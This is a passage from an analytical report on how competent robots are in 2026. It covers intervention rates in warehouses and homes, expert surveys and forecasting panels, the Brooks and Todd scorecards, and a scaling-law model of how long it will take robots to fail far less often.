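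The exceptions are mostly in logistics. Dexterity (2026), which makes a two-armed robot that loads lorries, says its robots have performed more than 100 million autonomous actions at customers' sites, but that figure doesn't show how many of them failed. FedEx, which unveiled the loader with Dexterity in 2023, plans to extend automated loading and unloading to several American hubs over the next few years. However, Robots and Startups quotes FedEx's chief executive as saying early in 2026 that the robots were still in the pilot stage and "not ready for prime time yet". In car manufacturing, Salivio (2026) reported in July, in *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests*, that the Zurich company Mimic Robotics is testing and deploying a model with Audi.

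In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute, about one every 40 seconds. Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast, which would be about 180 boxes an hour. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse added. This is the kind of skill that Chollet describes as bought with training data, and it can be commercially worthwhile if the range of products changes slowly.

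Whether such a robot pays depends largely on how often a person has to step in. *Introducing PhAIL* therefore measures the number of items moved per hour and the average running time before a robot fails or needs help. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation by PhAIL's makers, reports that by April 2026 the best model worked at 5% of human speed and needed help about every four minutes. If each rescue takes half a minute, one worker can look after at most nine robots. Together the nine would do 45% of one person's work, so the worker would get more done by moving the objects by hand.

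Those were openly available models with standard training, and commercial systems do better. Ambi's package sorters, built for that one job, drop something a few times an hour. Driverless cars do better still. Waymo's 4.9 remote interventions per 1,000 miles in California come to about one every ten hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. That is about 150 times as long as the best robot arm on PhAIL went between interventions in April, although a stuck car and a stuck arm are different problems.

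The most widely used home robots are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which move around but handle almost nothing. Robots with arms have only begun to arrive. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, Neo, with staff available to steer it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. This makes the robot's own ability hard to judge from outside, because people who see only the finished chore can't tell whether staff steered the robot. There seem to be no public figures for how often staff take over household robots.

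## Forecasts of robot competence

In 2026, capable robots failed about half the time on several tests set by outsiders, and forecasts of when that will change differ by decades. AI researchers have been predicting since 2016 when machines will be able to do particular physical tasks, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

### Laundry, Lego and wiring

The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the last two. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered questions about the future of AI, including when 39 tasks would become feasible. Four of the tasks clearly need a robot:

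- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop
- assembling any Lego set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware
- beating the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house, given only what a person would be told

"Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. For each of four tasks, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and the probability that the task would be feasible by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For laundry, that year was 2033 at the latest. Respondents expected house wiring to take longer.

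The 2033 forecast cannot be checked yet, but the 2016 survey gave earlier dates. Its 50% dates were about 2022 for laundry, late 2024 for Lego and about 2028 for the street race. The laundry date was too early, since no laboratory in 2022 was close to matching a shop employee. The Lego date also looks too early. Generalist AI has trained robots to build with Lego, but nobody appears to have shown one that can assemble any given set. The street race date may be about right or even too late, since robots have already beaten the human record over 100 metres.

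Forecasts of when a task will be feasible are hard to score, because a demonstration can prove that the task is feasible but the lack of one doesn't prove that it isn't. A robot that folds boxes with a 99% success rate after an hour of practice suggests that a determined laboratory might soon get a robot to handle laundry. A missed date also doesn't show that a forecast was bad, since a good forecaster should miss half of the dates they give a 50% chance. The direction in which forecasts later changed is more informative. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, the newer dates were later for 15 and earlier for only three.

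The researchers also seem to have got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected robots to fold laundry well before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and in a December 2024 survey their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, when there had still been no public demonstration of a robot folding laundry at shop speed. Experts were still badly split on the mathematical forecast in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel it surveyed that year put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

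One reason to discount these surveys' forecasts about robots is that they sampled AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, none of which specialises in robotics. Only 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the low response rate biased the results much, but even a representative sample of AI researchers would include few people with long practical experience of robot manipulation.

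### How wording moves the date

The surveys also asked when machines would do everything better and more cheaply than people, which includes physical work. The answer depended heavily on how the question was put:

| Question in the 2023 survey | 50% date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, naming the year for a given probability | About 2040 |
| All tasks, naming the probability for a given year | About 2057 |
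| All tasks, both versions combined | 2047 |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 2116 |

The first two rows come from two ways of eliciting the same belief, and the answers are 17 years apart. The gap between tasks and occupations is much stranger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates are almost 70 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a similar gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out that the occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. People who have just pictured a surgeon at work may think more about manual skill than people asked about "every task".

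Averaging the curves adds another problem. Suppose half the respondents are certain that robots will clean houses in ten years, and the other half are certain it will take 60. The average curve jumps to 50% in year ten and stays there until year 60, so one extra respondent on either side can move the headline date by half a century. Real answers are smoother but very spread out. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting the median expert's answers instead. The median expert gave a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%.

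### Forecasting panels

Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, AGI reaches a 50% chance of having arrived in roughly 2057.

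The panel's definition of AGI covers only "primarily non-physical" occupations and the non-physical tasks within them, so these dates are not forecasts about robots. A system could meet the definition without being able to pick up a sock. An expert who thinks robots will lag behind software should therefore give a later date for physical work.

An earlier LEAP question covered robots only in combination with other AI capabilities. Panelists considered several scenarios for the end of 2030. In the scenario with the slowest progress, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. In the same scenario, AI assistants match a competent person on well-defined computer tasks of up to an hour. A panelist who expected AI assistants this capable, but not the robots, had no matching scenario to choose.

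The way the institute scored that question caused a further misunderstanding. It asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario had come true, not how likely the scenario was. Suppose a panelist thinks slow progress is 70% likely, fast progress is 30% likely, and nine panelists in ten will recognise whichever one happens. The expected share choosing "slow" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, and the most likely share is 90%, but neither is the panelist's 70% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

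Forecasters also disagree in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecasting page on American manual jobs up to 2035. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoid robots experimental, citing their cost, limited speed and immature perception and dexterity. Another forecaster expects real effects soon because robot companies are targeting these jobs. Yann Riviere points out that replacing 7 million workers would take a great many robots, however capable the robots were.

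Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, the five-year total would be about 2.4 million worldwide. If each robot replaced one worker, that would account for a third of Riviere's 7 million. One humanoid company's chief executive predicts that 10% of American households will have such a robot by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots, far more than the forecast total.

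Shipments and investment are both poor measures of robot competence. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times. The annual State of AI report had predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because few of them did useful work. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that funding instead roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, though its publishers still think their doubts about the products were reasonable.

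### Two scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many readers at the time thought the predictions very pessimistic. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

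Brooks deserves credit for scoring his predictions in public, but their format favours a sceptic. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, for example that Americans won't be able to buy a flying car before 2036. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside everything would have a nearly perfect record for decades while telling people very little. Brooks also predicted that some things would happen *by* a certain year, which is riskier, and he judged some of these predictions "too optimistic", meaning that progress was slower than even he expected.

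He has also missed fast progress, such as SpaceX's increase in Falcon 9 launches from 46 in the rocket's first eight years to a total of 582 eight years later. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on a paper already published. Large language models fit that prediction, but he admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date.

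Brooks's scoring category "hemming and hawing" is especially useful for robots. He applies it to a prediction when the technology seems to have arrived but depends on people whom the company doesn't mention. A household robot that somebody steers from another city would belong there. He thinks forecasts fail because people assume that research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move together, when they all move at different speeds. He also thinks that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

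He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" over the decade to 2036. He adds that it may still improve a great deal, because today's robots are far below even that level. The prediction is hard to judge because it allows for such improvement and nobody has defined "pathetic". He is confident that robot companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, but less sure of his argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

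Benjamin Todd, who in 2025 wrote a widely read case for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, reached nearly the opposite verdict about AI in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

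Todd includes his own wrong forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

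These examples cover mathematics, programming, office work and revenue, but not robots, so Todd's finding doesn't contradict Brooks's. Forecasts about physical work have a mixed record. Robots did most of Holson's first list of chores much sooner than he expected, though a medal required only one successful video. Product forecasts, however, have been too optimistic. For example, Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides took nearly four times as long to arrive as Musk had predicted a million robotaxis would take. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders would also have been too optimistic in this case.

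How accurate AI forecasts appear also depends on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most prominent public predictions about AI and counts only one success among the five it has settled. None of the 11 predictions it covers is about robots. One of the four misses is Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The site grades it by whether the number of radiologists fell, which is only indirect evidence of how well networks read scans.

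### Two years or decades

In 2026 Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicted in Hindustan Times that a robot would be able to assemble its own siblings in less than two years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, after interviewing many roboticists for Understanding AI, thought that general-purpose robots still faced problems that would take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome. The main forecasts are about different achievements:

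| Forecast | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gajewski, 2026 | A robot assembles its own kind | Before the end of 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Folding laundry at shop speed is feasible | 50% chance by 2033 at the latest |
| Brooks, 2026 | Robots in use have dexterity close to a human hand's | After 2036 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
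| Lee, 2026 | Robots overcome the obstacles to general physical work | Many years, perhaps decades |

Gajewski and Lee could both be right. A robot that assembles copies of itself works on one product with known parts, and its makers can arrange the workplace to suit it and redesign the product to make assembly easier. Lee has in mind a worker who can rebuild an engine one day and put up kitchen cabinets the next.

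Gajewski and Lee disagree about planning. Gajewski argues that language models can already plan, so software will chain individual movements into complex tasks as soon as robots can perform those movements reliably. Lee doubts that planning and movement separate so neatly. He also thinks that models aren't reliable enough to string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks. If assembling a product took 500 steps, a robot that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would complete fewer than one product in 100 without a mistake. With a success rate of 99.99% per step, it would complete about 95. Gajewski's forecast therefore depends on a very large gain in reliability, or on robots that notice and fix nearly all of their own mistakes.

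Gajewski's forecast assumes that robot models will improve as language models have. Lee thinks the bottleneck is getting robots to work in new places without much new training data, because ordinary automation already does most of the jobs that justify a large effort on a single task. If he is right, training robots one task at a time will produce good demonstrations but few new customers.

Their standards for success also differ. Gajewski's robot must be able to do the job. Lee's must also run for hours without breaking down, be affordable to build and repair, and be extremely safe near people. Second Thoughts gives an example of why safety is harder for a household robot than for a self-driving car. A car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over or brake, but a robot that freezes may leave a pan on a hot stove or trip the person it was helping.

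### A model of the wait

A small calculation shows how reasonable people can end up decades apart. Suppose that a robot's failure rate F falls as a power of its training data, with no irreducible error, and that the data grows by a factor g every year. After t years the failure rate is

F(t) = F₀·g^(−at)

where F₀ is today's failure rate and a is the exponent from the scaling law. Solving for the time needed to reach a target F₁ gives

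t = ln(F₀/F₁) / (a·ln g)

Take a robot that fails at 30% of its chores and an owner who wants 0.1%. At 30 chores a day, that is the difference between nine failures a day and about one a month. Failures must fall 300-fold, and ln 300 is about 5.7. The wait in years is then:

| Exponent a | Extra data needed | Data doubles yearly | Grows 4-fold yearly | Grows 10-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
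| 0.5 | 90,000 times | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 180 million times | 27 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 trillion times | 41 | 21 | 12 |

Nobody knows which cell is right. The results from Xiaomi's robot in unfamiliar homes imply an exponent of about 0.3, but they come from a handful of measurements. Generalist AI's dataset grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in about five months, which is a little more than fourfold a year. An exponent of 0.3 and fourfold annual growth give 14 years. Optimistic assumptions of 0.5 and tenfold growth give five years, while pessimistic assumptions of 0.2 and doubling give 41, and neither set is absurd. These two forecasts differ about eightfold because the exponents differ by a factor of 2.5, the logarithms of growth differ by a factor of 3.3, and the two factors multiply.

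Forecasts also depend on what counts as "competent", so two people who fully agree about the technology can still give quite different dates. With a = 0.3 and fourfold growth, an owner who would accept 1% failures waits about eight years instead of 14. Each further tenfold cut in failures adds five and a half years.

The column for extra data shows that some of these waits are unrealistic. With a starting dataset of 500,000 hours, the top row requires 45 billion hours. In the five-year case, about 8 million robots would each have to record 5,000 hours in the last year to supply nine-tenths of that. This would be an enormous undertaking, but it is conceivable. The middle row requires more than a year of nonstop recording by everyone on Earth, and the bottom row requires about 17,000 years of it. If the exponent is 0.3 or lower, more data of the same kind won't get a robot to one failure in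 a thousand in either 14 or 41 years, so the improvement will have to come from something else.

The value of the data may also grow more slowly than the number of hours. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, runs a cleaning service whose staff wear sensors. Hindustan Times reports that the first three-hour clean is free and later visits start at $10 an hour, so an hour in a new home is apparently worth more to the company than another hour in one it has already recorded. A developer that doubles its hours by returning to the same kitchens has a g of less than 2 in this formula.

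### What the model leaves out

Adding an irreducible error E changes the wait to

t = ln((F₀ − E)/(F₁ − E)) / (a·ln g)

If E is 0.05%, half the target, the wait grows by only about 12%, but if E equals or exceeds the target, the robot never reaches it. A small floor can therefore go unnoticed for years while failures are still common, then stop progress just before the robot becomes good enough. Touch sensors could lower the floor where failures come from forces that a camera doesn't record.

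New methods can help more than extra data. Suppose a better training method cuts failures tenfold once, at every amount of data. This would save two years in the five-year case and almost 17 in the 41-year case, so a new method saves more time when the scaling forecast is more pessimistic. Practice on the real robot has already produced gains of this size on single tasks. It is unknown whether a method can do the same for a whole household of tasks at once.

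More training data doesn't reduce hardware faults. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A joint that bent every two seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in less than two years. Overheating is another problem. Second Thoughts reports that a human-sized robot produces about twice as much heat as a person and is worse at getting rid of it. But robots are getting cheaper, which makes it easier to collect data. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025.

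Safety rules can delay the use of robots that are already competent. Industrial robots must have a red button that cuts power to the motors. Brooks points out that a two-legged robot without power may fall on whoever pressed the button. His former company solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that used the motors as brakes, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for a machine that has to balance. The acceptable rate of injuries will also be far lower than one in a thousand chores, and proving that a rate is that low takes extensive operation, as it did with driverless cars.

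The omission that could change the answer most is AI that speeds up robotics research. Suppose that AI systems find enough improvements to halve the failure rate every year, on top of the gains from data. The formula becomes

t = ln(F₀/F₁) / (a·ln g + ln 2)

The five-year wait shrinks to about three years and the 41-year wait to about seven, and the disagreement about exponents and data then hardly matters. Todd's evidence doesn't cover robots, but it is relevant here because systems that have advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming might also design better simulators, training methods and hands. Researchers were divided in 2023 when Grace and colleagues asked them whether AI that did nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

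The halving is only an assumption, and robotics has a bottleneck that mathematics lacks. AI can write a proof and check it on a computer in a day, but a new gripper has to be built and then tested to find out how often it drops a glass. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and the robot has to make them in real time unless a simulator is accurate enough to replace them.
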